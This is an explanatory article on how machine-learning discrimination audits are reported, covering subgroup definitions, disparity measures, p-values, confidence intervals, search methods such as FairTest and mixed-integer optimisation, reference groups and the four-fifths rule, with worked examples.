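# Audit reports on machine-learning discrimination: what to disclose about each flagged subgroup, and whether readers understand and act on it

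## What an audit report is and how to read one entry

A discrimination audit tests whether a machine-learning system treats some groups of people worse than others. The system might screen job applications, set prices, score borrowers or predict who will need hospital care. The auditor collects the system's decisions about many people, splits those people by race, sex, age or another protected attribute (a characteristic on which law or policy restricts discrimination), and compares how the groups fared. In the audit report, the auditor describes what they tested, what data they used and what they found. The main part of the report is a set of entries, each about one subgroup, which is made up of the people who meet a stated condition, such as "women under 25".

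### Who writes the reports and who reads them

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts auditors by their tie to the company. First-party auditors are its own staff, second-party auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. The tie has a lot to do with who sees the findings. Companies rarely publish what their own staff find. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, had a contractor audit it and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Journalists and academics usually publish their findings. New York City and the European Union now require some companies to make audits public. The reader of an audit report may therefore be a developer, a manager, a regulator, a court or a member of the public.

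Most of these readers never see the system. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, says that regulators and procurement reviewers work from the report, not the code, and so can check only the report. Tomar did not study such readers, but other work suggests the same. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those audits cover platform rules, not discrimination as such. Outside readers get non-confidential versions of the reports and cannot verify that the auditors carried out the procedures they describe. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that companies generally resist opening their models to auditors, citing trade secrets and privacy.

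Not having the code may matter less than expected when a reader wants to know how far apart two groups are. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained a second set of models to act as the auditor and estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. They varied how much of each classifier's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own model was. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's model mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. These were toy systems with five inputs each, so the result may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who had substituted a false response. A reader with good counts can therefore check an auditor's arithmetic but can't tell whether the auditor or the developer was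 honest.

### The terms an entry uses

A small example from *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. A system selects 12 of the 40 people in group A and 80 of the 200 people in group B.

The *selection rate* is the fraction of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 30% for group A and 40% for group B. A *disparity* is the difference or ratio between a group's rate and that of the *reference group*, which is the group the auditor compares it with. With group B as the reference group, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75. Wang advises auditors to name the reference group every time and not to use a dominant group, such as men or white people, by default.

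In US employment practice, the reference group is always the group with the highest selection rate, and another group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that highest rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about four million real screening decisions from the vendor pymetrics. The vendor's algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. Under US guidance, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if it is also statistically significant.

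Two further rates require the auditor to know the right answer. Suppose 50 of a lender's applicants would repay a loan and another 50 would default. If the system approves 45 of those who would repay, its *true positive rate* is 90%. If it also approves 10 of those who would default, its *false positive rate* is 20%. "Positive" means that the system's output was a yes, and a yes can be bad for the person, as when a score predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed one such score and objected that false positives were more common among Black defendants than among white ones.

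A gap can also arise by chance. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a *p-value* as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In an audit, the model is usually that the true disparity is zero. For Wang's two groups the p-value is roughly 0.2, so if the system selected both groups at the same rate, a gap of ten points or more would turn up in about one audit in five. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the system is fair.

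A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that, if the same audit were repeated many times, would produce a range containing the true value in a stated proportion of the repetitions, commonly 95%. Wang's interval for group A's rate minus group B's runs from −26 to +6 points. Because group A has so few people, the data are compatible with both no gap and a very bad one.

### A real entry, line by line

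Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built FairTest, a program that searches a system's decisions for subgroups with strong disparities and prints a report on them. They meant it for honest developers checking their own work, though they also imagined a trusted auditor running it on a developer's behalf. Their sample report concerns the office retailer Staples. The *Wall Street Journal* had found that Staples often offered discounts to online customers who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store. The rule did not use income, but low-income customers generally lived farther from those stores and so paid more. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a similar rule on customers modelled on US census data, and used FairTest to look for disparities between customers with incomes below $50,000 and those with incomes of $50,000 or more.

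The first entry after the one for the whole population starts with the subgroup's size, 23,532, and its "context", which is FairTest's word for the condition that defines the subgroup. Here the condition is that state is California and race is white. FairTest does not print the subgroup's share of the population, but dividing its size by the reported total of 494,436 gives 4.8%. That total is the half of the simulated customers that FairTest set aside for testing, so both numbers count people tested, not people harmed. Although the entry is headed "white people in California", the people who fare worse are the 7,722 of them with lower incomes, or 1.6% of everyone audited.

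The next line has a p-value of 2.31e-24. The "e-24" means that the decimal point moves 24 places to the left, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation. The line also gives "NMI = [0.0051, 0.0203]", a confidence interval for normalised mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a customer's price from knowing their income group, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). This measure is useful for a program that must compare many kinds of association on one scale, but few managers would know whether 0.0051 is a lot.

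The entry ends with a table of counts, which is its most useful part. Of the 7,722 lower-income people, 606 (7.8%) got the high price, compared with 691 (4.4%) of the 15,810 higher-income people. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.8. FairTest prints the counts and rounded percentages, but readers have to calculate the gap and ratio themselves.

The table below does the same for all three populations in the sample. The counts and p-values come from FairTest, and the shares, gaps and ratios are calculated from the counts. The intervals use Wang's formula for a difference between two rates and are not adjusted for the number of subgroups FairTest searched.

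| | Whole population | White people in California | Black men in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 494,436 | 23,532 | 2,198 |
| Population share | 100% | 4.76% | 0.44% |
| High price, income under $50,000 | 15,301 of 249,468 (6.13%) | 606 of 7,722 (7.85%) | 52 of 1,253 (4.15%) |
| High price, income $50,000 or more | 13,867 of 244,968 (5.66%) | 691 of 15,810 (4.37%) | 8 of 945 (0.85%) |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.47 | 3.48 | 3.30 |
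| Approximate 95% interval for the gap | 0.34 to 0.60 | 2.80 to 4.16 | 2.05 to 4.55 |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.80 | 4.90 |
| p-value | 3.34e-10 | 2.31e-24 | 7.72e-05 |

### Why one number cannot stand for the finding

Across the whole population, the gap between lower-income and higher-income customers is less than half a percentage point, even though its p-value is about one in three billion. About 61 of every 1,000 lower-income customers got the high price, compared with about 57 of every 1,000 higher-income customers. Tramèr and colleagues describe the overall disparity as nearly zero.

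With almost half a million people in the test, even a very small difference can be clearly distinguished from chance. One of Wasserstein and Lazar's six principles is that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recommend using the confidence interval instead to see which effect sizes are compatible with the data. For the whole population, that interval runs from a third to six tenths of a point, so the disparity is real but small.

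The p-value for Black men in New York is about 230,000 times larger than the one for the whole population, so on that figure alone the evidence looks far weaker. Yet the gap is seven times as wide. A manager would rank New York last of the three populations by p-value but first by ratio. California's gap is slightly wider than New York's, but the two intervals are wide enough that the order could easily be reversed.

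The ratio of 4.90 warrants some caution too, because it rests on just eight higher-income men who got the high price. If twelve had, the ratio would have dropped to about 3.3, while the gap would have moved only from 3.3 points to 2.9. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. With the same men and the same prices, counting discounts instead of high prices gives a ratio of 0.97, because 95.8% of the lower-income men got a discount, compared with 99.2% of the higher-income men. That ratio is well above the four-fifths line that US employment guidance uses.

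Changing the reference group can reverse the finding. Across the whole population, 5.9% of customers got the high price, but only 4.15% of lower-income Black men in New York did, so this group did better than average. They did worse only in comparison with higher-income Black men in the same state, which is the comparison FairTest makes. A reader who skimmed the entry could wrongly conclude that the scheme charged this group more than other people.

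FairTest drops any subgroup whose p-value is above 0.05 after correcting for the number of tests, then ranks the rest by the low end of the confidence interval for the strength of the association. In the Staples simulation, 100 subgroups passed the significance test, but FairTest reported only 21 because it includes a subgroup only if the effect there is stronger than in the larger populations that contain it.

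These results come from a simulation, but the choice of which population to put in an entry has also mattered with real applicants. Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates for all applications taken together and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found similar overall rates. They then tested positions separately, as the US guidelines require, covering the 772 that had enough data on Black applicants. In 10.6% of these, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The impact ratio of 0.90 for the whole pool was accurate, but it did not show the disparities in those positions.

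### Four questions for every entry

A reader who has only the report needs each entry to convey four things: who the people are and whom the auditor compared them with, how many of them there are, how much worse they fare, and how sure the auditor can be. For the last three, Wang advises giving the subgroup's size, stating the gap directly, and attaching a confidence interval to the gap itself. FairTest's California entry contains the information for all four, but readers have to calculate the gap themselves, and the entry gives the uncertainty in units that hardly anyone uses. For a manager, the same entry might read: "Among white people in California (23,532 people, 4.8% of those in the test), 7.8% of customers with incomes under $50,000 got the high price, against 4.4% of customers with higher incomes. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 4.2."

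## How a subgroup is described in logical terms

An auditor who can put anyone they like into a subgroup can always find apparent discrimination. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a subgroup made up of high-income women and low-income men. Sex predicts income perfectly in this subgroup, however men's and women's pay compares overall, because the auditor chose its members by looking at their incomes. An auditor could do the same with a hiring system by grouping the rejected women with the accepted men. A manager can't act on such a finding, and a new applicant can't tell whether she belongs to the group, because all its members have in common is how the system treated them.

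Auditors define a subgroup by conditions on attributes such as age, sex and region, never on the outcome. Most use *conjunctions*, which join conditions with AND, as in "age under 25 AND sex = female". A *union of conjunctions* joins conjunctions with OR, as in "women under 25, or men over 60". A *tree path* is the series of splits that leads to one branch of a decision tree, such as "California, then white", and is equivalent to a conjunction.

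### Classification rules and extended lift

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, looked for discrimination in classification rules, the if-then patterns that software extracts from a database. They later described the method more fully in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini). They write a rule as A, B → C, where A is a group that may suffer discrimination, B is the context and C is the outcome. For example, a rule might link being Black (A) and living in New York (B) to having a bad credit rating (C).

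A can itself be a conjunction, because people may treat someone badly for a combination of traits without minding any one of those traits. Ruggieri and colleagues compare this to the superstition about a black cat crossing your path, which concerns the combination and not cats, black things or crossing a path in general.

The *confidence* of a rule is the fraction of people meeting its conditions who got the outcome. *Extended lift* compares the confidence with and without A:

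extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) ÷ confidence(B → C)

In the New York example, 25% of all New Yorkers in the data have a bad rating, compared with 75% of Black New Yorkers, so the extended lift is 3. The analyst sets a threshold in advance and treats any rule whose extended lift reaches it as discriminatory.

The group is compared with everyone in the context, including itself, which can understate the gap. If Black people were a fifth of the New Yorkers in the data, the rest would have a bad-rating rate of 12.5%, and the rate for Black New Yorkers would be six times as high.

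Extended lift, like the ratios in the Staples example, depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Ruggieri and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Thirteen were women who were not single, wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account. Eleven of the thirteen had a good rating, which gives an extended lift of 0.88 for "good" and looks harmless. But the other two had a bad rating, which gives an extended lift of 4.15 for "bad". The stricter version of the method therefore checks both outcomes.

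The highest lifts can come from very few people. Of eighteen customers who had large savings and had been in their jobs for one to four years, only two had a bad rating, and both were over 52. The rule linking older age to a bad rating in this group has a lift of 9, based on those two customers.

A rule can also reveal discrimination without mentioning a protected attribute. Suppose 95% of people in one New York neighbourhood have a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of its residents are Black. Even if all of the 5% without a bad rating were Black, they would be only a sixteenth of the Black residents. So at least 93.75% of the neighbourhood's Black residents have a bad rating, about 3.7 times the rate for the whole city. An auditor without data on race can still report this, but should state the census figures and the inference as well as the neighbourhood.

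### When each attribute alone looks fair

Suppose a company gets equal numbers of applications from Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It hires only 50 Black men and 50 white women. Half of those hired are Black and half are women, so separate audits of race and sex would find no disparity. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) uses these counts to illustrate the US case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women.

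A system can treat every group defined by a single attribute fairly and still treat people with a particular combination of attributes very badly. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python toolkit that searches for such combinations, and demonstrates it on synthetic data with three races and four age bands. The table below uses invented counts that reproduce the paper's result. It shows how many of the 24 applicants in each combination of race and age were approved.

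| | Age 0–18 | Age 18–30 | Age 30–45 | Age 45–60 | Approved, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Blue | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Purple | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Approved, all races | 18 of 72 (25%) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 72 of 288 (25%) |

In the example, every race and every age band has an approval rate of 25%, but the system rejects all the young Blue applicants. The toolkit outputs "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18", with a score of 0.111. In the table, this subgroup makes up 24 of the 216 rejections, or 11.1%, and none of the approvals. The score is the difference between those two shares, not the gap in approval rates, which is 25 percentage points.

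The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that allowing combinations would multiply the number of protected classes, and it does. With five races, two sexes and three age bands, a description can name one of the races or leave race open, which makes six choices. Sex likewise has three choices and age has four, so there are 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 descriptions. One leaves everything open and describes the whole population, so 71 subgroups remain. Ten of these have one condition, 31 have two and 30 have three. Adding a region with ten possible values raises the total to 791. On US census data with 14 protected attributes, the total is more than five billion.

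The number of possible unions grows much faster. The same five races, two sexes and three age bands give 30 full combinations, and an auditor who could join any of these with OR could form more than a billion groups. That is almost as much freedom as picking individuals, and it brings back the problem of arbitrary sets. An auditor who reports a union should therefore limit how many conjunctions it contains.

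### FairTest's tree search

No auditor can read through millions of subgroups, so software has to search them. FairTest, the program that produced the Staples report, does this by building a tree, which in the Staples case may divide customers by attributes such as state, race and gender.

FairTest starts with everyone in the half of the data that it does not reserve for testing, and measures how strongly income is associated with price. It then tries splitting this group by each available attribute. Splitting by state gives one group per state, while splitting by a numerical attribute such as age gives two groups, one on each side of a threshold. For each attribute, FairTest averages the strength of the association across the resulting groups. It chooses the attribute with the highest average, provided that this is higher than the strength of the association in the undivided group. It repeats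 the process within each new group until no further split strengthens the association. By default, it discards groups of fewer than 100 people and stops at five conditions.

This search is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never goes back. In the hiring example above, if race is the protected attribute and sex is a dividing attribute, one split by sex reveals the disparity. But the search can miss a pattern that appears only after two splits. Suppose low-income customers pay more than high-income ones if they are Black men or white women, and less by the same amount if they are Black women or white men. Splitting by race alone or by sex alone shows no disparity, so the search never makes the first split it needs to find the pattern.

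It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Tramèr and colleagues planted disparities in data on about a million synthetic customers, and FairTest reliably found strong ones that affected a few hundred people. It often missed weak ones in small groups because there was too little data. On census data, it examined a quarter to an eighth as many candidates as an unguided search and found disparities about as strong. These tests show that the tree usually finds a strong disparity, but not whether it finds the worst one.

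### Finding the single worst conjunction

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, set out to find the worst, and their method is the one in the toolkit. It uses *mixed-integer optimisation*, a general technique for problems in which some of the choices are yes or no. The data supply a value x for each person i and each possible condition j, such as "sex = female": x_ij is 1 if the person meets the condition and 0 if not. The solver then chooses two sets of values:

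- u_j is 1 if the description includes condition j, and 0 if it does not.
- y_i is 1 if person i belongs to the subgroup, and 0 if not.

Three constraints tie the members to the description:

- y_i ≤ 1 − u_j(1 − x_ij), for every person and condition. If the description includes a condition that the person fails, the right-hand side is 0 and the person is out.
- y_i ≥ 1 − Σ_j u_j(1 − x_ij), for every person. The sum counts how many of the included conditions the person fails. If the count is 0, the person is in.
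- Σ_i y_i ≥ 10, so the subgroup has at least ten people.

Without the first two constraints, the solver could choose people freely and would return a group such as high-income women plus low-income men. Within these limits, it looks for the subgroup whose share of one set of people, such as those approved, differs most from its share of another, such as those rejected. An extra yes-or-no variable allows either share to be the larger one.

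The solver can rule out whole families of conjunctions without listing each one, by showing that none could score higher than the best found so far. Němeček and colleagues call the final result globally optimal, and Matilla and colleagues call it "provably optimal". Both terms mean only that no other conjunction of the permitted conditions that covers at least ten people has a higher score in this dataset. A union of conjunctions, or a conjunction with different age bands, might score higher. Another sample of applicants might produce a different highest-scoring subgroup, and chance matters a great deal in a subgroup of ten people.

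The guarantee also depends on the solver finishing. Němeček and colleagues ran it on ten census datasets, at five sample sizes and with five random seeds each, and allowed ten minutes per run. It did not finish in time in 13 runs, all on large datasets with many protected attributes. Some failures are expected, because Kearns and colleagues showed that the general problem is as hard as one with no known efficient method. Hsu and colleagues add that solvers are fast partly because they use numerical approximations and shortcuts that are not fully rigorous. If the solver finds no unfair subgroup, that is good evidence that none exists, but not a mathematical proof.

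Even so, the method's scores are more repeatable than those of ordinary rule-learning programs, which matters to anyone who has to defend an audit. Němeček and colleagues adapted two such programs, Ripper and BRCG, to the same task, and both sometimes gave different scores when rerun on the same data.

Kearns and colleagues used a different score, which multiplies the gap in approval rates by the subgroup's share of the population. A follow-up paper, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026), proves that this score and the discrepancy score pick out the same worst subgroup. For any one system, the discrepancy score is Kearns's score divided by a fixed number, so both scores rank subgroups in the same order.

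### Handling age and other continuous attributes

Němeček and colleagues sort continuous values such as age into ten equal bands before searching. If a system disadvantages people under 23 and one band runs from 20 to 30, the search can only approximate the group, with a cutoff at 20 or 30. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids fixed bands by using a test from psychometrics, the field that checks whether exam questions work equally well for different test takers.

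FairTree requires the correct answer for each person because it analyzes the system's errors. Suppose essay-grading software marks students under 15 too low. FairTree computes the error for each essay, subtracts the average error, sorts the students by age, and keeps a running total of the differences. The total falls through the youngest students, whose errors are below average, and climbs back to zero through the older ones. It is lowest at age 15, where FairTree splits the students. If the errors were unrelated to age, the total would fluctuate around zero. FairTree divides the total by a measure of its normal variation and treats a peak or trough larger than about 1.36 as significant at the 5% level.

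A similar running total of squared errors shows whether the grades are more erratic at some ages than at others. When there are several attributes, FairTree corrects for the number of tests, splits on the attribute with the strongest evidence, and repeats the process in each half.

In Debelak's simulation of this case, with 600 students aged 13 to 18, FairTree identified age as the problem in all 200 datasets. The older tool SliceLine, which needs categories, did so in 2%. Debelak had divided age into quarters for SliceLine. These would run from roughly 13 to 14.25, 14.25 to 15.5 and so on, so one of them would include ages on both sides of the true boundary. This can't fully explain SliceLine's poor result, because it also found the right attribute only 40% of the time in a test where that attribute had two values. When the system penalised only boys writing on one topic, FairTree flagged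 the right attributes in every dataset.

These are small simulations by the tool's inventor. FairTree is also narrower in scope than the other two methods because it compares errors, not selection rates. If a hiring system learned from biased decisions and reproduces them accurately, its errors measured against those decisions will be small for everyone, and FairTree will not flag it.

### Linear scores and clusters

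Kearns and colleagues allowed a broader kind of subgroup, in which each attribute has a weight and a person belongs if their total exceeds a threshold. Suppose being young, female or disabled counts for one point each, and the subgroup is everyone with at least two points. This subgroup is already a union of three conjunctions: young women, young disabled people and disabled women. With ten attributes and weights such as 0.7 and −1.3, nobody could list the members' characteristics in a sentence.

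Any conjunction can be written as a linear score, and a linear score can also capture a disadvantage that several groups share. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because they want a single group that a company can do something about. They describe linear subgroups as considerably less interpretable, which seems right, though it is a judgement, not a result from testing readers. Auditing over linear scores can also be computationally hard. Hsu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can guarantee a useful audit in general, even when the attributes follow a bell curve.

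A cluster is even worse for the reader, because clustering software groups people who resemble one another across many attributes and lists the members without giving a condition for membership. Tramèr and colleagues point out that ordinary clustering doesn't take discrimination into account, so it may miss it. An auditor can look for a rule that roughly matches a cluster, but must then recalculate every figure for the people who meet the rule, because that group will differ slightly from the cluster.

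### What makes a description readable, and what it costs

The easiest way to improve a subgroup's description is to use plain names. The rules that Ruggieri and colleagues print from the German data include "existing_credits=(1.6-2.2]", which can only mean two existing credits, and "personal_status=female div/sep/mar", which means women who are not single. The second label also combines sex with marital status, so readers can't tell from a flag on it which of the two matters.

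Limiting the number of conditions makes a description shorter and usually keeps the subgroup larger, but leaves some subgroups unexamined. With a limit of two conditions, the auditor in the earlier example would check 41 of the 71 subgroups and miss any problem confined to, say, older Black women. The report should state the limit so that readers don't assume an unmentioned group was checked and found to have no problem.

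Cut-points involve a similar choice. A boundary with a meaning outside the data is easier to understand and act on. Němeček and colleagues give the example of age 40, which matters in US employment. A boundary derived from the data may fit the disparity better but fall at an odd value, like the 52.6 years in the German rules. One solution is to search with flexible boundaries and also report the figures for the nearest meaningful one.

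Readers also need to know what role each attribute plays. Tramèr and colleagues separate protected attributes, on which the auditor compares people, from contextual attributes, which define the population being compared. They add explanatory attributes, such as qualifications, on which the organisation may legitimately base decisions. In one half of a dataset on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. When FairTest compared men and women within each department, only one department had a significant gap, and it favoured women, admitting 85% of them and 63% of men. Both findings are correct but lead to very different conclusions, so the report should state which comparison it makes. FairTest can't settle whether applicants' choice of department excuses the overall gap, because that is a question of policy.

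Flagged subgroups can overlap heavily. From data on 1,000 German customers, Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 1.45 million rules that mention a potentially disadvantaged group and cover at least ten people each, so the average customer falls under at least 14,500 rules. Even a report that listed only the worst hundred could easily describe the same few people a hundred times. FairTest reports a subgroup only if it fares worse than the larger groups that contain it. This deals with nested subgroups, but not with those that only partly overlap. An auditor can merge overlapping subgroups into one entry, but this may hide that one part of the merged group fares much worse than the rest.

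Two descriptions can also score almost equally well. Debelak simulated essays in which boys mostly chose one topic and girls another, and the software penalised one topic regardless of who wrote about it. FairTree detected a problem in every dataset but identified the right attribute in only 66% of them. A company that received only the top-scoring description could waste time investigating gender when the software was penalising the topic. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy returns a single description, so it carries the same risk. The auditor should list any description that scores almost as well as the top one, and state how many people fit both.

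### Whether the combination adds anything

A flag on "women under 25" may mean that the system treats young women in a way that its treatment of women and of young people does not explain. Or it may mean only that the system disadvantages women and young people separately, so young women get both penalties. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, November 2026) argues that many audits of language models confuse these two cases.

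The usual test flags a combination of attributes if it fares worse than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression than it rates Hindu men. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman differs from Hindu men by three points on one scale and four on the other, a straight-line distance of five. The test flags her because five is more than three or four, even though the combination has no effect beyond the two separate ones.

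Their alternative, the *Additive Intersectional Screen*, fits a regression with a separate effect for each attribute value and none for combinations. It then measures how far each combination lies from the sum of its separate effects. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, it creates 2,000 artificial datasets that keep the separate effects but randomly flip the signs of the residuals. It flags a combination only if its distance is large compared with the largest distances in those datasets.

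Rahul and colleagues tested both approaches on 150 synthetic datasets in which no combination had any effect of its own. Of the 738 combinations in each dataset, the usual test falsely flagged an average of 66.1, and the new method 0.09. When they planted real interactions, the new method found 84% of them, while the usual test found 32% after they corrected how it allows for chance. The new method did worse when they rounded the answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale, raising at least one false flag in 20% of datasets.

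They then asked 13 open language models to fill in 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 fictional Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. The usual test flagged an average of 52 combinations per model (7.1%) and the new one flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine appeared on both lists, so the new test also flagged about 13 that the usual one missed. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest pairing in every model.

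The main test found little for caste, because many combinations of caste and class contained too few people. Rahul and colleagues then changed only the caste and class labels in individual profiles. This revealed an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models. An auditor who had stopped at the main test might have reported that there was none.

The study is a limited guide to discrimination audits. The models estimated personality and mental health rather than making decisions about people, and some of the effects were tiny. For example, a typical model's anxiety score for queer transgender people was 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the sum of the two labels' effects predicted. Only about half of the flagged combinations appeared again in a new sample of profiles.

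An additive result can still indicate a problem. Suppose a system selects 50% of older men, 40% of older women and 40% of younger men. If the two penalties add, it will select 30% of younger women, the lowest rate of the four groups. The company then needs to fix its treatment of women and of young people, because a special rule for young women would not address the cause. If the system selects only 20% of younger women, the combination of sex and age carries a further 10-point penalty. In the toolkit example, neither race nor age has any effect alone, so the whole 25-point gap comes from the combination.

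Whether two penalties interact can also depend on whether the auditor measures them in percentage points or ratios. Each penalty in the example lowers the selection rate from 50% to 40%, a drop of ten percentage points, or one-fifth. Subtracting ten points twice predicts a rate of 30% for younger women, while cutting the rate by a fifth twice predicts 32%. If the system selected 30% of younger women, there would be no interaction in percentage points but a slight one in ratios. An auditor who calls a disparity intersectional should therefore print the predicted rate next to the observed one and state how they calculated the prediction.

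## How many people are affected and how large the gap is

Once readers know who belongs to a subgroup, they need to know how many people that is and how much worse they fare. Take a lender that approved half of its 10,000 applicants. These invented figures divide the applicants by sex and age:

| | People | Population share | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 25 | 400 | 4% | 120 | 30% |
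| Men under 25 | 600 | 6% | 240 | 40% |
| Women 25 and over | 4,000 | 40% | 1,840 | 46% |
| Men 25 and over | 5,000 | 50% | 2,800 | 56% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 50% |

### Which people to count

An entry on women under 25 should give both their number, 400, and their share of the population, 4%. Readers need the number to judge how much evidence there is, and the share to judge how much of the lender's business the finding concerns.

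A reported rate may be based on far fewer people than the subgroup contains. The denominator of a selection rate is everyone in the subgroup, but the denominator of a true positive rate is only the people for whom yes was the right answer. Suppose a hospital tests a screening tool on 400 women under 25, of whom 12 have the disease, and the tool detects nine of them. The true positive rate is 75%, and one detection more or fewer would change it by about eight percentage points. An auditor who prints "n = 400" beside that rate makes it look much more reliable than it is. The false positive rate is based on the other 388 women, so each rate needs its own denominator beside it.

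Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An auditor who reports a true positive rate for loans should explain where the repayment outcomes for those applicants came from.

### The audit sample and the people the system serves

Auditors may sample small groups heavily to get enough data on them. If the lender's auditor took 400 people from each of the four subgroups, women under 25 would make up 25% of the sample but still only 4% of applicants. The approval rate would be 43% in the sample, compared with 50% among all applicants. The gap between young women's approval rate and the overall rate would shrink from 20 points to 13, even though the lender's decisions had not changed. The auditor should report both shares and use the shares of applicants to calculate the overall rate.

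It can also be unclear which population to use for comparison. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a claim that New York discriminates against women when it hires firefighters for Brooklyn. The comparison could use the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. US courts have rejected some discrimination claims because the population used was too broad.

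Even a complete set of applicants leaves out people the organisation discouraged from applying. Under the US hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a fairly small gap in selection rates may still count against an employer whose actions discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group more than others. An auditor can look for these missing people by comparing the applicants with census data. Němeček and colleagues designed their discrepancy score partly for such comparisons.

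### Difference, ratio and number harmed

The next table compares three of the lender's subgroups with men aged 25 and over, who have the highest approval rate. The last column is the subgroup's size multiplied by the difference in rates, which is how many more people in the subgroup the lender would have approved at the same rate as those men.

| | Difference | Ratio | Excess rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
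| Women under 25 | 26 points | 0.54 | 104 |
| Men under 25 | 16 points | 0.71 | 96 |
| Women 25 and over | 10 points | 0.82 | 400 |

The gap is largest for women under 25, whether measured as a difference or as a ratio, but almost four times as many women aged 25 and over were affected. A lender could justify helping either group first, but needs to know both the size of the gap and the number of people affected to decide.

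Ratios can make small differences look large. Approval rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, as do 40% and 80%, but the difference is one person in a hundred in the first case and 40 in the second. Reporting both rates avoids this problem.

The number of people harmed can also change how readers interpret a real report. In the Staples simulation, the gap across the whole population was tiny, but the counts from Tramèr and colleagues imply that about 1,180 more lower-income customers got the high price than would have at the rate for higher-income customers. For the two subgroups at the top of the report, the equivalent figures are about 270 for white people in California and 41 for Black men in New York.

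Although the excess is 104, nobody can say which young women would otherwise have got a loan. The figure also assumes that the lender could have approved every group at the best group's rate, which would have taken 600 more loans. If the lender had money for only 5,000 loans, equal rates would mean approving 50% of each group, and women under 25 would gain 80 approvals rather than 104.

### Choosing the reference group

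The figures for women under 25 therefore depend on the comparison:

| Reference group | Its approval rate | Difference | Ratio | Excess rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-treated group (men 25 and over) | 56% | 26 points | 0.54 | 104 |
| Everyone | 50% | 20 points | 0.60 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 50.8% | 20.8 points | 0.59 | 83 |

Whether a subgroup is compared with everyone or with everyone else makes little difference for small groups, but it matters for large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) treats the choice as minor, especially for small intersectional groups. If a subgroup's population share is s, its gap from everyone is 1 − s times its gap from everyone else. Men aged 25 and over are half the applicants, so their advantage is 12 points over everyone else but only six over everyone.

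Comparing a flagged subgroup with the best-treated group gives the largest gap. But in an audit of many small subgroups, the best-treated group's high rate may be due to chance, so the entry should give that group's size as well as its rate.

Some software compares each group with the majority instead. Watkins and colleagues object that this assumes the majority is always the best-treated group. A lender might approve 45% of white applicants, who are the majority, 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants would then be 0.89 against the majority and 0.67 against the best-treated group. Only the first ratio would pass the four-fifths rule.

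### The four-fifths rule and its objectors

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold at 80% of the highest selection rate of any group. US enforcement agencies have generally treated a rate below this threshold as evidence of adverse impact. For the lender, the threshold is 44.8% (four-fifths of 56%), so both groups of under-25s fall below it. Women aged 25 and over pass with 46%, despite their 400 excess rejections.

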